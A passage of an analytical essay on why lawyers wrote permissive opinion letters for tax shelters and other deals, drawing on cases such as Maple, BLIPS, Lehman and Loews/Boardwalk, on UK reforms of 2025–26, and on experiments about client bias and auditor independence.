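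Johannemann was sentenced to three and a half years for aiding tax evasion in four cases, which had cost Germany €374 million. Maple's former head of trading, who had cooperated fully, received a suspended two-year term and had to pay almost €2 million, close to what he had earned from the trades. The same court had earlier sent other Maple bankers to prison; the longest term was at least four years. The Federal Court of Justice rejected Johannemann's appeal in the summer of 2025, so he had to serve his sentence, and published its ruling on 16 September, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Freshfields Lawyer Loses Appeal Against His Cum-Ex Conviction* (2025).

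Freshfields paid €50 million to Maple's insolvency administrator and €10 million to end the Frankfurt investigation of the firm. The two payments equal about 16% of the tax loss. The firm had long insisted that its advice was sound, but later stopped saying so. When Johannemann was convicted, prosecutors in Cologne were still investigating him and other former Freshfields lawyers over their work for other banks.

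### British barristers and mass-marketed schemes

Maple was a bank with its own tax staff and a direct relationship with Freshfields, whereas the typical buyer of a British avoidance scheme has no tax staff and no direct relationship with a law firm. Most of the recent schemes are "disguised remuneration", in which workers receive part of their pay in a form that supposedly isn't taxable. An agency might pay a contractor £300 a week in wages and £700 as a "loan" that nobody expects back. The market is now fairly small. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025), the British tax authority's summary of a public consultation, puts the tax lost at £0.2 billion for 2023–24 and mentions 20 to 30 suspected promoters.

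Barristers are specialist lawyers who argue cases in court and write opinions on difficult legal questions. A promoter who can mention a senior barrister's opinion has a strong selling point, because few buyers can judge the law for themselves. HMRC's *Explanatory note* to the draft legislation accepts that most lawyers give legitimate advice but describes some whose opinions "underpin the marketing of avoidance schemes".

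A harsher complaint is that promoters know which barristers will give favourable opinions. Opinion shopping would work even if only a few barristers did so. The complaint is hard to test because legal professional privilege lets clients keep legal advice confidential, and the promoter, as the client, has no reason to reveal refusals.

The usual reply, which some respondents to HMRC made, is that a barrister answers the question asked, on the facts given. A promoter may supply incomplete facts, quote an opinion out of context or never show it to buyers, and the barrister can't easily object in public because the privilege belongs to the client. This defence is much like the one made for Linklaters' letter for Lehman, and it can be a good one. It is weaker when the barrister knows that the promoter will use the opinion to sell one scheme to hundreds of people, whose circumstances won't all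 match the assumed facts.

The profession seems to recognise this problem. The Revenue Bar Association and the Bar Council, which both represent barristers, suggested in their *Response to HMRC consultation document published on 26 March 2025* that prosecuting a promoter might be especially appropriate if no recent, comprehensive and independent advice covered the exact facts expected for the scheme's users.

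Evidence on how often these schemes fail is thin. HMRC says that most of them do not deliver the promised savings, but gives no count of court decisions to support this. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because HMRC chooses which cases to fight and many users settle. Records for individual barristers would be more informative. Suppose a barrister gives ten unrelated schemes a 60% chance of success each, and all ten fail in court. If the estimates were right, the chance of ten failures would be about one in 10,000. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, can order them to hand over privileged material, so it could begin to compile such records.

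### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The government consulted on new measures in March 2025, then published its response in July and a revised package in November. The resulting *Finance Act 2026* became law on 18 March 2026, according to *The Finance Act*, a guide from the accountancy body ICAEW.

| Proposal in March 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Remove privilege from an opinion if the promoter uses it to market a scheme | dropped in July 2025 |
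| Remove an exemption that keeps some lawyers outside the duty to disclose schemes | dropped in July 2025 |
| Let HMRC name lawyers who design schemes, even if all their work is privileged | enacted in 2026 |
| Let HMRC ban the promotion of particular schemes | enacted in 2026 in a wider form, with criminal penalties |

HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance schemes* (2025) explains that the new ban covers any marketed scheme with "no realistic prospect of success", and that HMRC's commissioners can ban others by regulation. The threshold is low, since a scheme with a 30% chance in court has a realistic prospect on most readings, although no honest lawyer could call it more likely than not to succeed. A promoter accused of breaking the ban would presumably produce a barrister's opinion as evidence that the scheme had a realistic prospect. The ban may therefore give promoters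 a new reason to buy opinions, even as other measures discourage lawyers from writing them.

HMRC expected the whole package to have a negligible effect on tax revenue. Many of the remaining promoters have some presence abroad, where British penalties are harder to enforce. HMRC can also order businesses to stop supplying a promoter who breaks the rules, but those orders do not cover legal services.

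### The profession's objections

Barristers objected most strongly to the plan to remove privilege. The two associations called privilege a cornerstone of the legal system, because people may hide facts from their lawyers if others can later read the advice. They added that the courts already deny privilege to documents created as part of a fraud, even if the lawyer knew nothing about it.

They also predicted that promoters would get around the change by not mentioning their opinions in advertisements, or by asking for advice orally. This could make the advice worse, since barristers might approve "more outlandish schemes" if nobody would see their reasoning. That is plausible, but a promoter who can't mention an opinion has also lost a sales tool. The government dropped the plan mainly because it thought other powers could achieve much the same result, though it also acknowledged the importance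 of privilege.

The main objection to the ban was that it could catch honest mistakes. The Bar's associations wanted the law to distinguish promoters who sincerely believe in a scheme from those who know it doesn't work, who can already be prosecuted for fraud. ICAEW warned that an adviser who made an error might have to argue that the advice had not been "marketed", a term the bill did not define. According to Tax Adviser's *Finance Bill 2025-26* (2026), the Chartered Institute of Taxation asked for a reasonable-excuse defence because the offence as drafted did not require dishonest intent. The institute still supported the clauses on lawyers who take part in promoting schemes.

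Those clauses let HMRC name a lawyer whose only role was to design a scheme in confidence. The measure removes a protection against being named but keeps the advice itself confidential, although the Act's heading, "removal of privilege exemption", sounds broader. The Bar's associations accepted the naming of lawyers who do not believe in their own schemes, but thought it unfair to name others, because a lawyer bound by privilege may be unable to answer the accusation.

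The government's solution was to let lawyers declare that their involvement stayed within certain limits, and HMRC would generally have to accept the declaration as fact. Under the July 2025 proposal, one acceptable ground was that the lawyer did not know enough about the scheme. Regulations on these declarations followed in June 2026. A false declaration can lead to a penalty and publication, so a lawyer who knew all about a scheme would take a risk by signing. But a barrister who wants to sign honestly has a reason to ask the promoter fewer questions.

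## Why the opinions were so compliant: what the cases share and where they differ

The British barristers' defence was that they had answered the question asked on the facts given. That defence is more convincing for some opinion givers than for others, which suggests that permissive opinions have more than one cause. The table compares five of the cases.

| | KPMG and Brown and Wood (BLIPS) | Jenkens and Gilchrist | Vinson and Elkins (Enron) | Linklaters (Lehman) | Freshfields (Maple) |
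|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the opinion giver? | KPMG, the promoter | the firm was itself the promoter | Enron | Lehman | Maple |
| What did the fee depend on? | sales: 1.25% of the tax loss for KPMG, at least $50,000 a letter for Brown and Wood | sales: a percentage charge | unclear for each letter; $162 million of work in five years | unclear | unclear |
| Who wrote the facts? | KPMG, for clients to sign | the firm's own lawyers | mostly Enron, in the deal documents | Linklaters, as open assumptions | the lawyer, who knew that important ones were false |
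| How wide was the question? | the whole tax claim, with the profit motive assumed | the whole tax claim, with the motive invented | sometimes only the last step of a transfer | English law on one standard contract | the buyer's right to a tax credit |
| Who else read the letter? | the IRS, if it asked | tax preparers, and the IRS if it asked | Arthur Andersen | the auditors could, but the American firm did not | unclear |
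| Who bore the loss? | the US Treasury, then the buyers | the US Treasury, then the buyers | investors and creditors | investors and creditors | the German treasury |
| Was the legal conclusion right? | doubtful | doubtful, and false for the backdated trades | sometimes correct but beside the point | probably correct | disputed, then rejected in 2021 |

In every case, someone who wanted the transaction to go ahead chose the opinion giver. But clients choose the lawyers in almost all legal work, and most of it causes no scandal. *The Limits of Lawyering* (Schwarcz 2005) cites an American Bar Association committee's estimate that lawyers deliver hundreds, if not thousands, of opinion letters to third parties every week. At 1,000 a week, that would be about half a million in ten years.

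The five cases became public because a company collapsed or an investigator obtained the files. Nobody has examined a comparable sample of sound letters, and most refusals go unrecorded. The table can therefore show that an explanation doesn't fit a particular case, but it can't show how often contingent fees or assumed facts lead to a bad letter.

### Dishonest individuals

The simplest explanation is that dishonest people signed the letters. It fits Daugerdas, whose team backdated trades, and Johannemann, who knew the trades differed from how he described them.

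Dishonesty does not explain the Linklaters case, since no investigator found that anyone there acted dishonestly. It is also a poor explanation for KPMG, where Mark Watson and Lawrence DeLap objected to BLIPS in writing and the firm approved it after each reviewer had relied on somebody else's judgment. Even at Jenkens, dishonesty does not explain why the board voted unanimously to hire Daugerdas, or why respected tax lawyers reviewed his opinions and let them go out.

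Allison Herren Lee, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), thought the problem went beyond a few individuals. In *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance*, Lee (2022) described lawyers who contrive the answer management wants. She called this far from the norm but said she had seen it several times in 25 years of practice.

### Fees and competition

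Another explanation is that approving shelters paid better than refusing to. Coffee argues in *Understanding Enron* that, in the 1990s, the expected cost of lawsuits fell and the expected gain rose for professionals who went along with managers' misbehaviour. His argument covers auditors and stock analysts as well as lawyers. Ritchie, working inside the market, made the same calculation in the KPMG memo. Rostain and Regan also count competition between firms among the causes of the shelter boom.

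A firm known for bad letters ought to lose other clients, but the executives who hire lawyers may prefer one who solves problems. Lee thought that refusing to give an opinion could harm a lawyer's reputation more than giving it. Schwarcz, who generally defends opinion givers, also accepts that a firm that withholds an expected opinion risks losing the client.

Fees explain BLIPS, Jenkens and PwC's $800,000 letter for Canal quite well, but they are a poor explanation for Linklaters' opinion, because there is no evidence that its fee depended on the answer. Fees also can't explain why firms under similar pressure behaved differently. The American firms that would not give Lehman an opinion presumably wanted its business too. Deutsche Bank earned money from BLIPS and still refused to vouch for the loan premium. Vinson and Elkins was receiving about $40 million a year from Enron when it first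 declined to call the Sundance transfer a true sale.

### Narrow questions and assumed facts

A lawyer can write an honest and accurate letter that still does harm, if the problem lies outside the question the lawyer was asked. This best explains the Linklaters opinion, and it also explains Vinson and Elkins's true issuance letters. It explains part of BLIPS too, where KPMG responded to Watson's doubts about profit by having clients sign a statement that they expected to make a profit.

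Outside lawyers can end up seeing only part of a deal without anyone planning it. Schwarcz points out that a client who hires a lawyer for one opinion will not pay for a review of the whole deal. As companies move more legal work in-house, their outside lawyers also see less of each transaction.

In Jenkens and Maple, however, the lawyers misstated the facts to support an answer they had already decided to give, so narrow questions do not explain those opinions. Daugerdas's team had designed the shelters and made up the clients' motives, and Johannemann knew how the trades worked. BLIPS also had a weakness besides its assumed facts, because KPMG's argument about the client's basis was doubtful even if every statement in the letter was true.

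### Uncertain law and loyalty to the client

When the law is unclear, a lawyer who wants to help can usually find a respectable argument, such as one based on *Helmer* for COBRA or on the German rulings about when shares change hands. But uncertainty alone should also lead to many refusals and warnings. Loyalty to the client may explain why so many lawyers said yes.

Schwarcz distinguishes advocates from opinion givers. An advocate looks for creative arguments, and an opponent is there to attack them. An opinion giver is supposed to predict what a court would decide, so accuracy matters more than creativity, and he thinks this is closer to an auditor's job. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court accepted that accountants could be liable for accounts that did not fairly present a company's position, even if they had followed the accounting rules. A lawyer who writes an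 opinion letter with an advocate's habits may overstate the client's chances without meaning to deceive anyone.

This explanation does not fit the backdated trades at Jenkens or the misdescribed trades at Maple, because no reading of the law could make false facts true. It also does not fit Linklaters, which found English law clear enough to write "will" in its opinion.

None of the four explanations covers every case, but they can work together. Fees and loyalty give a lawyer a reason to approve a shelter, and unclear law and assumed facts let the lawyer do so without obviously lying.

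### How Loews got its opinion

A Delaware lawsuit shows that combination in unusual detail. In 2005 Loews Corporation put its gas pipelines into a partnership called Boardwalk and sold units in it to the public. Loews could later buy out the public investors, but only if a lawyer gave an opinion that Boardwalk's tax status had materially reduced the maximum rates it could charge, or was reasonably likely to do so.

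In March 2018 the federal energy regulator proposed to end a tax allowance for pipeline partnerships. Marc Alpert, Loews's general counsel, asked Michael Rosenwasser of the law firm Baker Botts for the opinion. Rosenwasser had drafted the buy-out clause himself, while at Vinson and Elkins. The trial judge, Laster (2024), in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, describes what happened next:

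1. Greg Wagner, a Baker Botts partner who specialised in energy regulation, wrote that the proposal was not final and would not affect Boardwalk's rates. Four minutes later Alpert asked for a call, and Rosenwasser told him that "we're already there".
2. Rosenwasser reasoned that rates depended on costs and that costs included the tax allowance, so removing the allowance would lower rates. In fact, rates could change only after a formal case that looked at all of a pipeline's costs.
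3. Boardwalk's head of rates, who had earlier found minimal risk, supplied new figures that simply subtracted the allowance. They treated it as certain that every pipeline would face a rate case at once and lose.
4. Rosenwasser asked another law firm, Richards Layton, whether a fall of more than 10% would be material. He told it that an outside expert had modelled the fall, which was untrue.
5. Loews also wanted the law firm Skadden to advise that it could reasonably accept the opinion. Skadden objected to some of the wording. Alpert threatened to fire it, and later told colleagues that it "fell into line".

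Loews bought out the investors that July. The regulator's final rule, issued the day after the deal closed, had no effect on Boardwalk's maximum rates.

Laster found in 2021 that Baker Botts had not given its opinion in good faith, and awarded the investors almost $700 million. Loews argued on appeal that the lawyers' many internal worries showed how careful they had been. Careful lawyers do raise such worries, but Laster found that Baker Botts had settled every open point in Loews's favour. If there had been five evenly balanced points, a neutral lawyer would have settled them all in Loews's favour only about 3% of the time.

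The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award in 2022 without reviewing the finding of bad faith. According to the Florida Bar Business Law Section's *The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026), the court held that the partnership agreement shielded Boardwalk's general partner, which Loews controlled, because the general partner had relied on the advice of counsel. That counsel was Skadden, so advice that Alpert had obtained under threat protected his side from the flaws in the Baker Botts opinion.

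The case is still open. In *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, Traynor (2025), writing for a majority of the Delaware Supreme Court, sent some of the investors' other claims back for a new decision. The court's January order, *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026), added to those a claim that Loews had unjustly enriched itself through the buy-out.

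### The arithmetic of opinion shopping

Alpert got a yes by going back to a firm whose specialist had just said no. A client can also try other firms, and this works even if they are all honest and resist pressure.

If half of all deals are sound, and an honest firm approves 90% of sound deals and 10% of unsound ones, then a deal it approves is 90% likely to be sound. Out of 100 sound and 100 unsound deals, it approves 90 sound ones and 10 unsound ones.

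Now suppose the client can ask ten such firms, which make their mistakes independently, and show only a favorable opinion. The chance that all ten refuse an unsound deal is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so about 65 of the 100 unsound deals get a favorable opinion. Practically all the sound ones do too, so a deal with a favorable opinion is now only about 61% likely to be sound (100 out of 165).

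| Firms the client may ask | Sound deals that find a signer | Unsound deals that find a signer | Chance that an approved deal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 88% | 53% |

A regulator who investigated any one of these firms would find nothing wrong, because each still judges nine deals in ten correctly.

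Real firms' mistakes are correlated because the firms read the same cases and hire from one another. If all ten always gave the same answer, asking ten would be the same as asking one, and a yes would still mean a 90% chance that the deal was sound. If they all gave the same answer on half of the deals and judged the other half independently, about 38% of unsound deals would get a signature from at least one firm, and the chance that a signed deal was sound would fall to about 72%.

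Shared errors therefore make shopping less effective, but they also make second opinions less useful. If a reader insisted on two approvals, approvals from independent firms would imply a 99% chance that the deal was sound, while approvals from firms that always agreed would imply only 90%. The two BLIPS letters had many nearly identical paragraphs, so the chance they implied was probably closer to 90%.

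A firm's approval is less reliable if the client gives every firm the same false facts, because the firms then share the same error. Suppose that 30 of the 100 unsound deals depend on a false statement that no firm checks, so that firms approve them as readily as sound deals. A single firm then approves 27 of those 30 and 7 of the other 70. A deal it approves has only a 73% chance of being sound, even if the client has asked no other firm. A client who knows of a firm that signs everything needs to ask only once, and that firm's letter is no evidence that the deal is sound.

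*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, a 2009 paper by the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, models the same problem in credit ratings. In the model, every rating agency makes an honest, unbiased estimate of an asset's quality, but the seller can see several ratings and publish only the best. The agencies nearly agree about a simple asset, so the seller gains little by shopping. They disagree more about a complex asset, so the best of several ratings is likely to be too high. Adding more agencies makes the bias worse because the seller has more ratings to choose from.

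The pattern is similar for law firms. If firms misjudge only one deal in 100, being able to ask ten of them lowers the chance that a favorable opinion is correct from 99% to 91%. If they misjudge one in ten, it falls from 90% to 61%. The model therefore predicts the most opinion shopping for complicated transactions such as tax shelters and off-balance-sheet deals.

Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors take the published rating at face value. A reader of an opinion letter who knew how many firms the client had asked could allow for the client having selected a favorable opinion, but auditors and tax authorities normally do not know this, because clients can keep refusals confidential.

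Opinion shopping probably matters less in these cases than one might expect from the arithmetic. KPMG and Jenkens had little need to shop because they signed letters for their own products. Lehman is the clearest example of shopping, but it not only changed firms but also changed the question from one of US law to one of English law.

### Should lawyers be gatekeepers?

One possible remedy is to make lawyers answerable to the people who bear the loss. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, calls a professional a gatekeeper if a company may be unable to complete a transaction without that person's approval. In *The Attorney as Gatekeeper* (2003), he argued that lawyers who work on public companies' securities already act as gatekeepers to a limited extent, and that the SEC should set standards for that role.

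Critics object that a gatekeeper's duties conflict with loyalty to the client, and that clients will confide less in a lawyer who might block them and so break the law more often. Coffee replied that such duties should not discourage useful conversations and would probably increase the lawyer's influence. The Sundance deal only partly supports this, because Vinson and Elkins's refusal led to a new contract that changed little in practice. Coffee also wanted standards of independence, which might have helped in that deal.

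Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, takes nearly the opposite view of structured finance, in which a company moves assets such as unpaid customer bills into a separate entity that raises money from investors. He argues that the true sale letters for these deals are typically correct and deal only with bankruptcy law. If the letters help to mislead anyone, he says, it is the company's own investors, but the letters are not written for them, and they could have read about the risks in the footnotes to the company's accounts.

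He adds that lawyers are badly placed to weigh a deal's wider effects, such as those of a takeover that makes a business more efficient but eliminates a thousand jobs. If a lawful type of deal does too much harm, he thinks, legislators should ban it or make the companies pay. Schwarcz (2006) repeated that a company's managers, not its structured finance lawyers, are responsible for protecting its investors.

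Schwarcz states clear limits to this argument. A lawyer who sees a warning sign, such as an undisclosed side agreement or a request to make an unreasonable assumption, must investigate and, if the doubt remains, decline to give the opinion. By that test, KPMG should not have issued the BLIPS letters, and Andrews and Kurth should have stopped when Enron explained in its memo that it always planned to repay early.

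Coffee (2005), in *Can Lawyers Wear Blinders*, summed up Schwarcz's position as letting lawyers wear blinders until they recognise a fraud. The main weakness of this position is that a lawyer who looks at less of a deal will see fewer warning signs. Schwarcz suggests that outside lawyers could sometimes ask the client's in-house lawyers to confirm that the whole transaction is legal. But Enron's in-house lawyers did no better than its outside ones, and at Loews the general counsel applied the pressure.

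His factual premises are also questionable. As evidence that the letters are typically correct, he cites an email from a law firm partner who worked on such deals. He also disclosed that he was a consultant in a case about such opinions. Lehman is a strong counterexample to his point about footnotes, because even a diligent reader of its accounts would have missed Repo 105.

Schwarcz is right that lawyers should not have to approve the business merits of every deal, but Linklaters could easily have asked which transactions its letter would cover. A broader duty has its own problems. *The Tax Lawyer as Gatekeeper* (Perkins, 2014) argues that the gatekeeping role the US government has given tax lawyers is imprecise and inconsistent, and that it creates needless conflicts with clients.

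Any such duty also needs enforcement. Lee said in March 2022 that in almost 20 years the SEC had never brought a case for breach of its rule on reporting violations up the ladder. The Regulatory Review's *Erroneous Legal Advice as a Corporate Asset* adds that state regulators, who have limited resources, tend to pursue only small law firms that can't afford a long fight, whereas the firms in these cases were mostly large.

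Lee had also seen bad advice protect the executives who asked for it. In some SEC investigations, staff knew who was responsible for a misleading disclosure but hesitated to charge them because lawyers had been involved in the decision. She suggested requiring law firms to investigate warning signs, to document the basis for their advice when they give it, and perhaps to run quality controls like those at audit firms. If the records included opinions the firms declined to give, regulators could also begin to measure opinion shopping.

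## Experiments on how a client's wishes change professional judgment

Researchers can test how much a client's wishes change professional judgment by giving similar people the same problem and varying only the answer the client wants. A case history can't show this, because nobody knows what the same lawyer would have written for someone who wanted the opposite answer. The experiments let researchers study motivated reasoning, in which people look for and weigh evidence in ways that lead them to the conclusion they want, often without noticing. If the effect is strong enough, honest professionals could write permissive opinions.

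### Tax advisers and the search for precedents

Before writing an opinion letter, a tax adviser looks for court decisions on similar facts. In 1999 Bryan Cloyd and Brian Spilker reported two experiments in which tax professionals did this research knowing which answer the client preferred. The participants concentrated on cases that supported the client. They then overrated the client's chances in court and gave more aggressive advice.

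An adviser who weighs every case fairly can still overestimate a client's chances by reading more favourable cases than unfavourable ones. Suppose there are twenty equally relevant past decisions, ten for the taxpayer and ten against. An adviser who reads five of each might put the client's chances at 50%, while one who reads seven favourable and three unfavourable decisions might put them at 70%, which is enough for a "should" opinion on Rothman's figures.

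In a follow-up, *The Effects of Supervisory Advice on Tax Professionals' Information Search Behaviors*, Cloyd, Spilker and Wood (2012) gave 83 experienced tax professionals a simulated research task. They varied the client's preferred position and the supervisor's initial view. Participants with a stronger confirmation bias thought the evidence for the client was better, and those who thought so recommended the client's position more strongly. But the predictions generally held only when the client had made a loss. This could be chance, since each of the four groups had only about 21 people, or the bias may depend on the type of problem.

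Advisers might behave differently in real work, where a bad recommendation can get them sued. *Determinants of Tax Professionals' Advice Aggressiveness and Fees* (2004) partly addresses this concern by using a questionnaire about actual tax-planning work. It found that the client's own aggressiveness, and the risks and rewards of the engagement, affected how aggressive the advice was. It can't show that clients changed their advisers' minds, since aggressive clients may choose advisers who are already aggressive.

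Some results point the other way. *The aggressiveness of tax professional reporting* (2013) found no link between client pressure and aggressive advice, possibly because regulators and the public were watching the profession closely at the time. A dissertation, *The effect of source credibility on tax professional judgment in consulting engagements*, found that people reviewing a colleague's memo were most thorough when it came from the firm's national tax office and the firm itself had started the project, a kind of work that people expect to be biased. BLIPS was this kind of project, and some of KPMG's reviewers noticed its problems, but the firm approved it anyway.

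### Whether stricter standards help

Requiring a higher confidence level, an obvious remedy for permissive opinions, may not make advice less aggressive. Andrew Cuccia, Karl Hackenbrack and Mark Nelson tested the idea on tax practitioners in 1995. Practitioners with a reason to be aggressive interpreted a vague professional standard loosely. When the researchers replaced it with a stricter one, these practitioners interpreted the evidence more generously instead, and their advice stayed about as aggressive.

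If the rule asks for a "realistic possibility" of success, an adviser can decide that 25% is realistic enough. If it asks for one chance in three, the adviser can decide that the odds are really 35%. *Auditors' Incentives and Their Application of Financial Accounting Standards* (Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1996) similarly found that experienced auditors justified aggressive accounting through their interpretation of the accounting standards. This may partly explain why KPMG's "more likely than not" threshold, which was stricter than its profession's, did so little to stop BLIPS.

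Fear of the consequences seems to make advisers somewhat more cautious. In *The Effects of Exposure to Practice Risk on Tax Professionals' Judgements*, tax professionals recommended an aggressive position more strongly for a low-risk client than for a high-risk one, although the clients' transactions were identical. That caution protects the adviser, but the law is the same for both clients, so the advice for at least one of them was distorted. Monsour's *Tax Preparation Standards* (2006), however, describes mixed findings on whether official penalties make accountants more careful.

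Reputation may matter too. Accounting & Compliance Alert's *Auditors Who Also Prepare Clients' Taxes Use Less Aggressive Tax Positions* (2016) reports a study whose authors thought these auditors feared embarrassment if the IRS overturned a claim. But that fear does not always restrain auditors, since PwC was Chesapeake's auditor when it wrote the $800,000 letter in *Canal*.

### Law students who took a side at random

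Practising lawyers tend to overestimate their clients' chances, but that could be because they choose clients they already agree with. To avoid this problem, Eigen and Listokin (2012) surveyed students in moot court competitions, which are practice appeals, at four American law schools over two years for *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* The students had not chosen their side, and at three of the schools the assignment was effectively random. By the end, they were biased towards the side they had argued. Half had spent more than 30 hours on the case, so the bias might have needed weeks to develop.

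For *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), Spamann ran a short experiment in his own classes at two leading American law schools between 2016 and 2019. The 391 students worked in groups of three on a real insider trading case, *U.S. v. Newman*. In each group, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one played a Supreme Court justice. In most semesters, the students got their roles in class, read for 15 to 30 minutes and argued for ten. They then predicted the winner in an anonymous survey.

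| Role | Share predicting that the government would win |
|---|---|
| Government's lawyer | 50% |
| Justice | 40% |
| Defendant's lawyer | 20% |

The two sides differed by 30 percentage points, give or take 11. The gap was about the same in the one semester when students received their roles five days in advance.

A prediction that the government will win is in effect a "more likely than not" opinion. Arguing for the government made students two and a half times as likely to give such an opinion as arguing against it did. By then they had no client to please and no reason to lie in an anonymous survey, so most presumably believed what they wrote.

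Spamann also tested a simple remedy. In the last two semesters, half the students first read a reminder that their role had been an advocate's and that he now wanted their view as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points with the reminder, compared with 31 points in the classes and groups that had their roles on the day and saw no reminder. But only 51 of the students who saw the reminder had argued a side, and the margin of error on their gap was 26 points. The bias probably persisted despite the reminder, but the reminder could have reduced it by a fairly large amount.

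More demanding exercises have worked better. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which participants wrote down the weaknesses of their own case, which eliminated the bias. In another experiment, by Mark Schweizer, participants estimated the components of a probability separately and then saw what their estimates implied when combined. Neither study tested lawyers or asked legal questions, so the results may not carry over to opinion letters.

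Spamann's experiment has other limits. The Supreme Court never heard the *Newman* case, so nobody can say which group of students predicted best. The students also argued the case before predicting its outcome, whereas an opinion giver usually doesn't have to argue it in front of anyone. On the other hand, the students stood to gain nothing from a favourable answer. A partner who might lose a client by saying no is under much more pressure.

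### Judges and lawyers who resisted their politics

The results of one large experiment are more encouraging about legal training. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave 1,554 people two problems about the meaning of a statute and told them to decide as judges.

In one problem, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve on the Mexican border, and the question was whether this counted as depositing junk or debris. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing illegally, and half read that they were construction workers building a border fence, a difference that should not affect what "debris" means.

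Whether the case involved aid workers or construction workers had a large effect on the general public's judgments. Among people who favoured social hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% found that the construction workers had. Among people with egalitarian and communitarian values, 52% found against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. The second problem, about a police officer who leaked information to a family planning centre, produced a smaller split along similar lines.

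The next table averages the results from the two problems. The effect is how much more likely participants were to find a violation when that finding suited their values.

| Group | Participants | Effect, in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 800 | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 | ±12 |

The judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines, much as the public did, when the researchers asked them about the dangers of climate change and legal marijuana. Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect people's judgment from bias only while they are doing legal work.

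There are good reasons to doubt that this protection extends to a lawyer with a paying client. The participants were playing judges, and nobody had hired them to find for one side. The researchers also supplied the facts, whereas the worst opinion letters depended on doubtful facts, such as whether a client expected a profit. Deciding whether to believe a client is closer to judging the risks of climate change than to interpreting the word "debris".

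Students in this study seemed less resistant than lawyers, although the margins of error overlap, and this weakens any direct inference from Spamann's students to experienced lawyers. The tax experiments are a better guide because their participants were working professionals doing their usual kind of task, and many were still swayed by an imaginary client who paid them nothing. A direct test would have practising lawyers write the same opinion, while varying who the client is and whether the fee depends on the answer.

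### Changing who chooses and pays the checker

The best evidence on fees comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports their emissions to the regulator. The factory picks and pays the auditor whose report it needs, as a client does with the lawyer who writes an opinion letter.

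Under the rules, an auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose the right to practise, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants and made four changes there:

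- The researchers, not the plant, picked the auditor, at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. The approximate results for all pollutants were:

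| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. The old reports also put suspiciously many plants just below the limit for airborne particles, with 73% between 75% and 100% of it. The re-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

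In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations where the factory wasn't paying them. So although honest firms might have been keener to join the new system, that doesn't explain the result. Unconscious bias is also an unlikely explanation for most of the false reports, because a pollution reading leaves little room for interpretation and some audits under the old system were priced too low to cover the cost of taking one.

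The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

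Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they can't say how much of the effect came from taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the factory. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business despite the re-checks, and a factory could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody re-checked the readings.

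A legal opinion is harder to re-check than a chimney's emissions, because no instrument measures a client's chances in court. Credit ratings are a closer comparison, since they are also forecasts. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The study was observational, but it suggests that who pays affects judgments as well as measurements.

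### How much of the compliance could be honest

Spamann's results give a rough estimate of how much loyalty alone could bias an honest lawyer's judgment. The two sides' predictions were 30 points apart, so if both roles distorted judgment equally, each shifted about 15 students in 100 towards the side they had argued. An effect of that size could easily turn a doubtful "no" into a "more likely than not" on a close question, such as whether *Helmer* covered the options in COBRA.

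Loyalty to the client explains less well why every doubtful point goes the client's way, as happened at Baker Botts. With five evenly balanced points, loyalty that raised the chance of favoring the client on each from 50% to 65% would raise the chance of favoring the client on all five from about 3% to about 12%. A lawyer's judgments on related points are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher. Even so, bias of the size Spamann measured would leave most such letters with at least one point against the client.

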